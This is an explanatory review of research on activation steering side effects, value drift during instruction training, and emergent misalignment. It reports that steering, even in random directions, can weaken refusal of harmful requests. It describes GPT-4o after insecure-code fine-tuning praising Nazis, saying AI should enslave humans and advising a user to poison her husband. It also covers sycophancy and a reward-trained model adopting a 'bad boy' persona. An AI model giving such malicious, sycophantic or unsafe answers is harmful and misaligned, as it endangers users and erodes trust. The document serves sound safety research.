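Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness makes it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer includes the uncertainties, while an answer that focuses on them covers less of the subject. Ong and colleagues didn't test that explanation, but they retested such reversals and confirmed nearly all of them. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one detectably changed the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign.

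This is a problem for a common safety check, in which an engineer compares a steering direction with the direction for some behaviour she wants to protect. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u||v|),

which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Since u·v equals v·u, the check has to make the same prediction whichever behaviour she steers. For thoroughness and uncertainty, one of the two predictions must be wrong. No other measure of similarity can avoid this, because how alike two things are doesn't depend on which comes first.

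The asymmetry is easier to understand if the direction that produces a behaviour differs from the direction used to recognise it. Suppose each activation consists of only two numbers.

| Behaviour | Direction that steers it | Direction that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Steering towards thoroughness adds (1, 0), which changes the uncertainty reading by 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. Steering towards uncertainty adds (0, 1), which changes the thoroughness reading by 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1. Each direction also raises its own behaviour by 1. The two steering directions are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, which would predict no side effect.

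Even if a quarter of the pairs have opposite signs, a similarity check could still get the sign right for seven effects in eight. But in practice, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviours left out of the fitting, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. The best version also differed between models, so an engineer couldn't know which to use without first measuring the side effects she wanted to predict.

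### Forecasting side effects from the unsteered model

Ong and colleagues turned the difference between steering and detecting into a forecast. They collected between about 1,300 and 2,000 ordinary replies from each model, without steering, and had the judge score them. From these they trained a detector r for each behaviour, which reads the activations four or five layers after the point where steering would enter. They also fitted a grid of numbers W that predicts the activations at the later layer from those at the earlier one. The forecast effect of steering in direction v is then

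(Wv)·r.

Wv predicts what the added vector becomes after passing through the layers in between, and its product with r predicts how much the detector will respond to it. The full table took about 128,000 steered replies per model, so the forecast takes far less computation. It also covers behaviours nobody has managed to steer, since it only needs a detector for them.

As a test, the team predicted the side effects of each behaviour without using any measured effects of that behaviour. They then checked whether the largest 10% of predictions had the same sign as the measured effects. The sign was right in 68% of cases for Gemma-3-4B, 78% for Gemma-3-12B and 71% for Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

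Plain cosine similarity did almost as well on its own largest predictions, with 66%, 75% and 67%, and the differences could be due to chance. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking a direction's side effects from most negative to most positive. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Noise in the measurements would have limited even a perfect forecast to a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9, so there is still a lot of room for improvement.

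The forecast is also poor at finding the largest effects. Its top tenth of predictions included only about a fifth of the largest tenth of actual effects, though it got the sign right for at least 90% of those it found. How far a behaviour moves depends mostly on the behaviour itself, because some are sensitive to almost any steering. An engineer who has a table of measured effects for other directions can find the large effects better than the forecast does by looking up which behaviours usually move. The forecast is useful for deciding what to test first, but it can't show that a direction is safe.

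### When steering weakens refusal

Steering a model for an unrelated purpose can make it refuse harmful requests less often. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports this effect for directions learned from harmless examples, including one meant to make a model produce a particular data format. Steering made the opening words of a refusal less likely and made the model's activations on harmful requests more like those on harmless ones.

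The second change looks more like a failure to recognise harm than a change in how much weight the model gives it.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of behaviour. The team used five steering methods on three small models, trying to remove refusal, reduce false or unsupported statements, or reduce bias. As with the deliberate moral edits by Huang and colleagues, reasoning hardly changed, with average shifts below 2%. The largest shifts were in moral and political answers and in social behaviour, such as agreeing uncritically with users and trying to prolong conversations.

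Removing refusal reduced scores on simple moral dilemmas by as much as 26%, but the damage ranged from severe in Llama-3.1-8B to negligible in Qwen-2.5-7B. As with the Californian patient, the Qwen model's conduct changed while its stated judgement of right and wrong stayed much the same. But choosing the right answer to a dilemma doesn't show how much the wrongness of a request affects whether a model helps with it.

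Steering for accuracy also had moral side effects. In one setup, making Llama-3.1-8B more faithful to the documents it was given also made it more likely to answer harmful requests, much more biased, and worse at the moral dilemmas. Steering to reduce false statements moved political answers by up to 28% to the left in one model and 25% to the right in another. Because these shifts were opposite, the steering directions probably happened to overlap with different things in different models, rather than the models picking up some political content in accuracy itself. Siu and colleagues call this kind of explanation a hypothesis.

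The researchers found ways to reduce the side effects. By default, they rejected any steering setting that changed the model's replies to ordinary requests too much. Without this filter, the side effects often more than doubled. Steering only on relevant prompts also reduced them in most cases, but didn't eliminate them.

### Does overlap with refusal explain the loss?

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They steered towards traits such as openness, flattery and describing oneself as self-aware, then measured how often the models answered harmful requests. Steering usually changed this rate by less than 15 percentage points for plainly worded requests. When the requests were worded to get round refusals, steering raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50.

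A trait's meaning poorly predicted how steering towards it changed other behaviour. Steering towards opposition to LGBT rights made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. An edit towards a prejudice could therefore look like a safety improvement to anyone who counted only harmful replies.

Li and colleagues trace the effect to a refusal direction, which they computed by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. In five of the six models, a steering direction's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variance in how steering affected harmful answers. This seems to contradict Ong and colleagues, who found no positive correlation between similarity to their own refusal direction and the effect on refusal.

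The studies differ enough that both could be right. Ong and colleagues made their refusal direction differently, used weaker steering on the Gemma models, and scored strictness on borderline requests instead of counting harmful answers. They also tested about 50 directions per model. Li and colleagues appear to have tested only about nine, judging by the statistics they report, and their 85% figure comes from the kind of request that gave the clearest result. A strong correlation among nine hand-picked traits may not hold for other traits.

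A further test by Li and colleagues also suggests that the overlap is only part of the cause. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, then

v* = v − (r·v)r

is the steering direction with the overlap removed. If v is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), for example, v* is (0, 4). Steering with v* should leave refusal nearly unchanged if the overlap does most of the work. In fact, it reduced the average effect on harmful answers by only 11% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers restore some of the component they removed.

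### Why random directions seemed harmless in one study and harmful in another

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Rogue Scalpel* that even steering in a random direction can raise the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed scores by a negligible 0.007 points. Both teams express steering strength relative to the average length of an activation, so the strengths they used can be compared.

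| | Ong and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the random direction | Probably about 0.15 | 0.5 to 0.75 in the main test |
| Measure | Average change on a scale of 1 to 4 | Share of replies that give harmful help |
| Result | About 0.007 points | From 0% to about 4% or 5% on average in two models |

The figure of 0.15 is based on the assumption that Ong and colleagues ran their control on Gemma-3-4B, where the usual strength was 0.02. If so, Korznikov and colleagues steered three to five times as strongly as in that control, and at least 25 times as strongly as in ordinary steering on that model. Their models still worked well at this strength. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a general knowledge test, for instance, fell by less than one percentage point, so an engineer might not have noticed that anything was wrong.

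The measures also differ greatly in their sensitivity to rare failures. Suppose 4.6% of replies to harmful requests (the average rate for Llama) go from complete refusal (4 points) to no refusal (1 point). The average score on those requests falls by 0.046 × 3, or about 0.14 points. If only one prompt in six contains anything to refuse, the average over all prompts falls by about 0.02, well below the 0.1 points usually detectable in the large table. Serious failures are what matter for refusal, and a small change in the average may hide a few of them.

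Korznikov and colleagues also tried steering with directions that are supposed to represent a single harmless concept. They took these from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. On average, these directions weakened refusal about as much as random ones did. Of 1,000 such features, 817 led the model to answer at least one of 100 harmful requests. A feature for Portuguese had the effect its label describes, but it also led the model to comply with a request it had refused before.

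Features that stopped the model from refusing one request often did not stop it from refusing others, so dangerous features are hard to list. This inconsistency also suggests disrupted processing more than a new attitude to harm, since a model that had become indifferent to harm would probably comply with many similar requests.

### Removing the safety cost

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found a better way to repair a steering direction. They use the same subtraction as before, but a program searches for the direction r to remove instead of taking the standard refusal direction. The search is meant to make the steered model at least as likely as the original to begin refusing a harmful request, while keeping the intended effect of steering close to what it was and not increasing refusals of harmless requests.

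They tested the method on directions for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered, averaged over seven wordings of the requests.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original steering | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
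| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The repaired directions kept 105%, 88% and 113% of the intended effect on average. They also worked with wordings that the search had not used. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous sometimes rose compared with the original steering, by about four percentage points at most.

The model steered towards power-seeking still showed that trait when most of the loss of refusal had been removed. This is good evidence that the model didn't answer harmful requests simply because the trait had changed its goals.

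They aren't fully separate, however. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits in one test on Llama, the program restored refusal by making the model refuse about half of the harmless requests too. The successful repairs also overshot on the two Qwen models, which refused more harmful requests than they had before steering. Most people would welcome that, but it is another unrequested change.

Li and Kasneci checked refusal, the intended trait and, in further tests, some general abilities, but not the dozens of other behaviours that Ong and colleagues found to be sensitive to steering. A repaired direction might still make a model less candid about its uncertainty, for example, and these tests would not detect it.

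On Llama, the original steering often weakened refusal whether its strength was positive or negative. The large table would also show little or no effect in such a case, because a straight line fitted across the full range of strengths is nearly flat if refusal falls at both ends. Ong and colleagues found only mild curvature in their data, but they didn't test Llama.

### Steering compared with asking

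An engineer could also just tell the model how to behave. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including written instructions and further training, on two Gemma models. For 500 concepts, they measured how clearly the requested concept appeared in the model's replies and how much each method damaged fluency, ability and safety. Side effects generally grew with the strength of steering. Any steering method that produced more of the intended concept than a well-written instruction also caused more side effects overall.

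The simple difference of averages did badly. In a test of 50 concepts on the smaller model, it raised the score for the intended concept by 0.31 points out of a possible 2, while an instruction raised it by 0.96. It also reduced fluency by 0.26 points, compared with 0.01 for the instruction. Yang and colleagues used the same layer for every single-layer method, which may not have suited them all equally.

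Weak steering sometimes improved other measures slightly, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the gain. Like the evidence from random directions, this suggests that the effects of steering depend on the content of the direction as well as the strength.

An engineer can't gradually strengthen an instruction's effect the way they can with steering, and the best steering methods produced stronger effects than instructions could. The overall comparison also weights eleven kinds of damage equally, so a method could rank well while weakening refusal if it didn't harm fluency or mathematics. Someone worried about values would have to look at the safety measures separately, and the methods' rankings did change from one measure to another.

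## Instruction training and a model's stance on contested questions

An engineer can tell a model how to behave only because its developers have trained it to follow instructions. They do this to make the model useful, not to give it opinions, but *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) found that the training also changes whether a model takes sides on questions such as immigration and abortion. One general-purpose set of training examples made models more neutral, and another made them more supportive.

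### From text predictor to assistant

Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam. The first stage of instruction training is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on requests paired with good answers.

The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same request, one of which a person or another model preferred. Bhatia and colleagues tested three methods for this stage:

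- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate model to score answers, then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no scoring model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with their probabilities at the start.
- Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the comparison with the start, and nearly stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer leads by a fixed margin.

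None of these methods is likely to change a model's stance unless the two answers differ in stance. If both answers support immigration and people prefer the clearer one, the model mostly learns to write clearly.

### How to score a stance

The team used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, adapted from prompts by people in 75 countries. One question on immigration was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The model answered each question five times. OpenAI's GPT-4o then read each answer and gave the probabilities that the reply supported the topic, opposed it or took neither side. A reply in favour of closing the gates counts as opposing immigration.

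Averaging these probabilities over all the replies on a topic T gives the model's score at a point t in training:

v(T, t) = (support, neutral, oppose).

The three numbers add up to 1. Two of the researchers checked 100 replies by hand and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 replies.

The size of a drift is the change in one of the three numbers between the start and end of a training stage:

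drift magnitude = v(T, end) − v(T, start).

Its speed is the fraction of the stage that the model needs to get close to the highest or lowest value it will reach:

drift time = steps to come within the 95% confidence interval of that value / total steps.

For example, the smallest Llama model, with three billion weights, became more neutral on immigration during fine-tuning on the WildChat dataset. The drift magnitude was 0.38 and the drift time was 0.09. Suppose the model's values for support, neutrality and opposition started at (0.35, 0.40, 0.25) and ended at (0.17, 0.78, 0.05). The drift magnitudes would be −0.18, +0.38 and −0.20. They always add up to zero, so any gain in neutrality must come from support, opposition or both.

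Training made three passes through 255,751 examples in batches of 128, or about 5,990 steps, so the drift time of 9% of training is about 540 steps. The team saved a copy of the model only every 500 steps, so the model had probably reached its new level by the first saved copy, after about 64,000 examples, and possibly much sooner.

### Two ordinary datasets, two sets of opinions

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen base models, with between three and eight billion weights, using two datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca has about 52,000 practice tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote.

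On immigration, training the small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca raised that share by only 0.01 and the share of supportive answers by 0.15. The other models and topics showed the same contrast. The datasets explain it fairly well, since 72% of the WildChat examples closest to the test questions were neutral, while 67% of the closest Alpaca examples were supportive.

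The team found no drop in the models' scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so those tests did not reveal the change.

### When preference training changes a stance

The second stage seemed to do much less. Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two popular collections, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each, and report "minimal to no value drift". That is fair for abortion, where no share moved by more than 0.13 with UltraFeedback, but too strong for climate change, where PPO raised support for action by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27. Both increases are bigger than the shift towards supporting immigration that Alpaca caused.

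They attribute the small effects to the fact that the preferred and rejected answers in these collections usually take much the same stance and differ in style. To test this, they had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting and one opposing the topic. They then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table gives the results on immigration for the small Llama model.

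| Earlier fine-tuning | Method | Change in support when training favoured support | Change in opposition when training favoured opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| WildChat | DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| WildChat | SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca | PPO | +0.07 | +0.37 |
| Alpaca | DPO | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Alpaca | SimPO | +0.06 | −0.02 |

Preference training can change stances a lot when the two responses in each pair disagree. With DPO and the same settings, training on the UltraFeedback pairs changed each share on immigration by at most 0.12. Subject matter may also explain some of the difference, because the new pairs all concerned the 11 topics, whereas the standard collections cover many kinds of requests.

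The evidence comparing methods is weaker. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the stances from fine-tuning, and they attribute this to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. But in the model fine-tuned on Alpaca, PPO increased opposition to immigration more than DPO did. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was also 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. That alone could explain much of DPO's larger effect on the WildChat model.

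Other work points to supervised fine-tuning as the more influential stage. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal update from 2026, attributes most safety-relevant properties of the Gemini models to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, though the team warns against assuming the same of other models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in SmolLM3, a small open model. The model abandoned right answers for wrong ones 25% of the time before supervised fine-tuning, 53% after it, and 43% in its finished form.

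### Five training paths and eleven mixtures of opinion

Bhatia and colleagues' first experiments used whatever opinions were already in the data, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled them in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans or evangelical Protestants and everyone else, had different majority answers. They reworded half of the questions for training and kept the other half for testing. They made 11 versions of the training data, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

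They trained three base models, each with seven or eight billion weights, along five paths that all began with supervised fine-tuning. Some paths added DPO, and some added group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes eight answers to a question and training favours those that score above the average of the eight. The agreement score is the number of answers matching the first group's majority, divided by the number matching either group's majority.

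All three models tended to exaggerate the mixture. For example, when 60% of the answers in fine-tuning were Democratic, the Llama model agreed with Democrats 72% of the time. Part of this exaggeration comes from counting only the model's most likely answer, since a model that gives one party's answer a 60% probability on every question will count as agreeing with that party every time. The exaggeration was smaller when the team used the full probabilities, but it didn't disappear.

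They also tested how easily further training could remove a political preference. They started with 11 Llama models whose preferences ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, and looked for a final training mixture that would make each one agree equally with both parties.

| Path | Average amplification (Llama, political party) | Starting models that no final mixture could balance |
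|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.8 points | 0 of 11 |
| Then DPO | 17.9 points | At most 2 |
| Then GRPO | 11.4 points | At most 2 |
| Then DPO, then GRPO | 0.2 points | 4 |
| Then GRPO, then DPO | 17.3 points | 3 |

These results confirm that supervised fine-tuning strongly influences a model's answers. A second round of it with a roughly even mixture of answers from both sides removed every preference, while DPO with an even mixture left the models close to where they had started. But the results also revise the idea that the first stage fixes a model's preferences, because DPO could reverse most of them if a clear majority of the new answers came from the other side. When DPO followed balanced fine-tuning, it amplified the mixture more than fine-tuning did. The order of DPO and GRPO, which the earlier paper didn't test, also mattered.

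Liu and colleagues repeated all five paths for the party questions with two more random seeds, which changed the order of the examples and other random elements. Agreement scores typically varied by 0.01 to 0.08, so chance can't explain the main pattern. Bhatia and colleagues don't report repeating their training runs.

The papers' findings on ability differ somewhat. Most of the models in the later study scored lower on tests of general knowledge and common sense after training. The Llama model, for instance, fell from 67% to about 62% on the knowledge test. The drop didn't depend on which opinions the data contained, so the test scores still didn't indicate the change in opinions.

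The models answered by giving an option's number, and when Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too. A model that had learned Democratic answers would then tend to give Republican ones. Liu and colleagues infer that the models had learned preferences for the option numbers. Such a preference is a poor candidate for a value, because a value should not depend on the order of the options. The result also weakens the evidence that opinions spread to the untrained questions, because a habit of choosing high or low numbers could produce some of the same shift. Bhatia and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring written replies.

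One experiment is harder to explain by option numbers. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite preferences answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics problems with written solutions, and then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved slightly towards their teachers' opinions in every combination they tried. Pope and colleagues had suggested that attitudes could pass through worked solutions. But the effect was small. The teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 points on average, and their students' scores by between 1.5 and 5.6 points.

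### What a model can do and what it does by default

A model that won't say whether immigration should stop may still be able to write a good speech for either side. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) separates what a model can do when prompted ideally from what it does by default, such as how readily it answers and at what length. A third category covers how reliably the model carries out instructions, such as keeping to a required format.

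Seven models that already followed instructions were trained further on legal or medical material. After legal training, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters gained 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on a test of following instructions, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4% and its replies became less wordy. Defaults changed far more in other models. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, Gemma models became 55% less willing to attempt requests that lacked some information, and their replies became 39% less wordy. Under matched conditions, direct preference optimization (DPO) lowered scores by less than 3% on average, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by nearly 13%.

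Thede and colleagues didn't measure opinions, but their distinction helps interpret the stance scores, which record defaults. Nobody asked Bhatia and colleagues' neutral models to argue for a side, so there is no reason to think the models had lost the ability. A default also isn't necessarily a value. Using bullet points, for example, is a default too.

### Change of values, change of manner or first values

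When a model stops taking sides, its values may have changed, or it may have learned not to express them. It may also have acquired a consistent way of answering where it had none before.

A change in how the model talks, rather than in its underlying stance, is a good explanation for much of the WildChat result. When the researchers sorted 500 of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A model that learns to say it has no personal opinions may still have the same stance, just as a civil servant who stops talking about politics at work may still vote the same way.

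Training can apparently also make models less reserved. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained models to favour coastal or southern sports teams and expected each to pick up the politics of its region. Both models gave new political answers, but these were similar and followed no clear party line. The researchers suggest that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, because the original model usually denied having any.

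Unlike the civil servant, whose vote we can find out, a model may have no hidden opinion. To look for one, researchers could give the model a task in which it can't stay neutral, such as dividing a budget between border control and housing for refugees. If it divided the budget the same way before and after training, while its replies became neutral, only its manner would have changed. Bhatia and colleagues didn't try anything like this.

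Instruction training plausibly forms a model's first values, because base models seem to have few settled positions. Liu and colleagues' base models chose the first option on at least 95% of the questions, so the team didn't try to infer values from their answers. The base version of SmolLM3 switched from right answers to wrong ones 66% of the time, and from wrong answers to right ones 73% of the time, which doesn't suggest much commitment to either.

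Bhatia and colleagues report only average stance scores, which can't show how settled a model's stance was. A base model with 50% support and 50% opposition might consistently support immigration on half the questions, or it might take a different side each time it answers. The five replies to each question could distinguish these cases. If the replies contradicted each other before training and agreed afterwards, the training would have produced a stable stance where there wasn't one.

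Neutrality could be a value if a model keeps to it under pressure and across different wordings. Some evidence suggests that even-handed training produces weaker commitments than one-sided training. After a model sided with one party on a question, Liu and colleagues added a line to the prompt favouring the other party's answer, such as a claim that most people chose it. Llama models trained on balanced data at both training stages still slightly favoured one party, and they switched on 21% of the questions where they had sided with it. Models trained to favour one party at both stages switched on 2% or fewer. However, "balanced" here means agreeing with each party about half the time rather than declining to take sides.

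We can only show that training changed a model's values if the model had values beforehand. Liu and colleagues came closest to showing this when they repeated their experiment with models that already followed instructions and leaned towards one group. After supervised fine-tuning on the party questions, these models' agreement scores differed by only 0.02 on average from those of models that had started from scratch, so the new examples had almost completely replaced their earlier leaning. This would be strong evidence of a change in values if the models had given the same answers when the order of the options was reversed.

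## Training on insecure code that changed a model's conduct elsewhere

Unlike the base models that Liu and colleagues trained, GPT-4o already had settled habits, and it almost never gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards it gave malicious answers 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment in a 2025 paper of that name. A model is misaligned if its conduct conflicts with what people want from it, in these experiments mostly by giving malicious, deceptive or harmful answers.

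### Six thousand pieces of flawed code

Each example paired a programming request, such as writing a function to copy a file, with code that an attacker could exploit, without mentioning the flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the team found the wider effect by accident. They asked the trained model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, and its answer was 15. Its rating of its own alignment was 40, so they began to ask it about other things. It refused to provide a recipe for napalm, but its other answers included praise for the Nazis, a claim that AI should enslave humans, and advice to a user fed up with a husband to poison him.

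The team had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The 20% is the rate on eight questions that the team selected. On 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a better guide to how the model would answer people in general.

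The effect also varied between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer malicious answers than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code. Among the open models, the effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

### The same code for a legitimate purpose

Betley and colleagues trained two kinds of control model, and neither became broadly misaligned. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on security.

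The second control comes close to the sham edit that was missing from the study of ten edited facts. It used the same answers and the same amount of training, so neither the flawed code nor the disturbance of further training can explain the effect by itself. The difference was the apparent intention behind the code. A teacher who asks for a flawed example gets what she wants, but a programmer who asks for a working function and gets one with a hidden flaw is given something harmful without warning. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learned malice only when malice would help explain the examples.

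The researchers also compared the model trained on insecure code with one trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The second model gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, so emergent misalignment isn't just a loss of refusal.

Later work complicates the result for the legitimate-purpose control. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the control with the newer GPT-4.1. The model still gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, with a note that the task was for legitimate purposes. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. GPT-4o, the model in the original study, reached only 0.3%.

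Nadaf couldn't reproduce the contrast in the answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the legitimate-purpose version. Nadaf did find a difference in the expected direction in the first adjustment to the weights, but it was only about 7% as large as what the two datasets had in common. The original control is good evidence that apparent intention mattered in GPT-4o, but other models may not draw the same distinction.

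### A general character already in the model

The leading explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthens one of them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI made the main case for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

They first showed that training on data other than code can have the same effect. They wrote sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Training on each set made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, more so than the insecure code did, while training on correct answers to the same questions didn't. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. This counts against the view, in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety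 alignment", because that version had little safety alignment to begin with.

To look inside the model, the team used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that Korznikov and colleagues used to break activations into separate features. Theirs had 2.1 million features, learned from part of the text on which GPT-4o was originally trained. They then worked through four steps:

1. They recorded how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after harmful fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much they had increased.
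2. They took the top 1,000 and steered the original GPT-4o towards each one, to see which produced malicious answers.
3. They steered the misaligned models away from the same features, to see which restored good answers.
4. They read the documents that activated the ten most effective features most strongly.

The most effective feature, which the team named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others responded to sarcasm, satire and joking bad advice. Raising the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, and lowering it suppressed such answers in the models that harmful training had misaligned. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature in both directions and saw the conduct change with it. They chose the ten strongest features from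 1,000 candidates using the same questions they used to measure the effect, so they may have overestimated it, but the features worked across models trained on different subjects.

Why would training on bad code strengthen a villain? Suppose that the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the assistant in a conversation is malicious, and that a malicious assistant is L times as likely as a decent one to write a given reply. After n such replies, the odds are

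odds after = odds before × Lⁿ.

If a malicious assistant is twice as likely as a decent one to write a hidden security flaw (L = 2), ten examples multiply the odds of malice by 1,024, raising them from about 1 in 1,000 to about even. If the user asked for the flaw, a decent assistant would write it too, so L is about 1 and the odds barely change. A model whose estimate of the assistant's character has changed will also answer questions about marriage and politics differently.

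Fine-tuning doesn't literally do this calculation, but Wang and colleagues argue that strengthening a malicious character is one way to make the training examples more likely. The calculation also overestimates the effect. It implies overwhelming odds in favor of a malicious character after 6,000 examples, but the model still gave acceptable answers to most questions.

Other experiments support the explanation. In one by Wang and colleagues, a grader rewarded a reasoning model called o3-mini for giving wrong advice. The model became misaligned too, and sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona. It can't have copied a malicious tone from the reward, which is only a score. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model towards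 a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested whether the character exists before the harmful training begins by giving the model the same reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because only the instruction changed, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. The differences were similar for four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed these speaker directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the speaker directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.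 However, removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples, which may be the only reason the character did not spread.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to the persona study, looked at the features that harmful training had weakened most. The one that fell furthest is normally active at the start of each assistant reply and seems to represent ChatGPT's ordinary helpful manner. Restoring it brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. But lowering such features in the original GPT-4o did little to make it malicious, so losing the usual character apparently isn't enough unless a bad one replaces it.

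### How little training reversed it

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 small steps, which they report as 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

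The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on another subject seems to have suppressed the model's general bad character but left more of what it had learned from the insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misconduct hadn't quite returned to their starting level after 180 steps.

Even though 120 examples can reverse the change, the model could still do a lot of harm in the meantime, and a developer who hasn't noticed the problem won't repair it. The easy reversal does suggest that the model's earlier dispositions had survived in some form, since 120 pieces of secure code contain no instruction about how to treat a spouse. Similarly, the Australian patient's return to his wife after his mania was evidence that his feelings for her had survived.

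### Incoherence, question format and differences between models

Training that damages a model can make it say strange things, which a judge may mistake for malice. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but odd datasets, one expressing unpopular artistic tastes and the other full of toilet humour. About 5.9% and 4.5% of its coherent answers, respectively, then counted as misaligned. When they scored one set of answers with different judges and slightly different thresholds, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The 6% rate that Betley and colleagues found on their larger set of questions is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

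The code's oddness can't explain the original result, though, because the legitimate-purpose control contained the same code. Incoherence can't explain the strongest cases either. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on bad advice, while 99% of their answers were coherent.

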